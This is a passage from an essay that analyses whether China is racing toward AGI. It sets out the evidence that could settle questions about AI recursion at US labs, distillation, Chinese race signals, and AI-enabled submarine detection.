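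Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has made the strongest case that China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes the story. The companies' interest is a reason to check the story, but it doesn't make the story false.

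Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is pursuing AGI partly by putting AI into industry and city life and letting it learn from them. If they are right, analysts who look only for huge training runs could miss a serious Chinese effort.

China may also intend to follow closely instead of trying to win. Mueller suggests in the RAND collection that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results, and then put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. This strategy would make sense only if they did not expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive advantage, or were very confident in their spies. If they followed it, they would have little reason to sabotage American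 AI, since they would be relying on it for research.

The public record suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that the Chinese state mainly wants AI to strengthen the economy. The government's initial caution about letting companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips is hard to reconcile with an all-out race, in which it would presumably have wanted every chip it could get. No public evidence shows a state crash programme for superintelligence. The record is fairly good evidence of what China has done so far, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond if Congress funded an American project.

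### Evidence that could decide it

The Anthropic assessment could be checked fairly easily. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the evidence METR could not publish. METR or another evaluator could also repeat the work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI using the same index. If the index also showed a steady pace at Google, the doubling at Anthropic might reflect the company catching up or changing its methods. If all three companies had sped up, and sped up again six months later without additional chips, recursion would look much more likely.

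American companies could learn how much copying helps Chinese models keep up by blocking suspected distillation for a year and seeing whether those models fell further behind. If skilled government hackers tested the companies' security, the results would show how much a foreign state could steal, though the government would probably keep them secret.

China would probably show early signs if it began to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reasons for thinking that no race had begun in 2025 suggest what to look for. If Beijing paid for one enormous training cluster, restricted its leading researchers' travel and told companies to stop publishing their best models, the combination would be hard to explain as industrial policy.

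The nuclear question is the hardest to settle. The US Navy could test whether AI can find American submarines using the Navy's best sensor data, and China could run the same test on its own submarines. But each would keep the results secret, and even if today's AI failed, a superintelligence might succeed. If current AI began finding submarines that had previously been safe, Fearon's countermeasures would become urgent well before anyone built a superintelligence.
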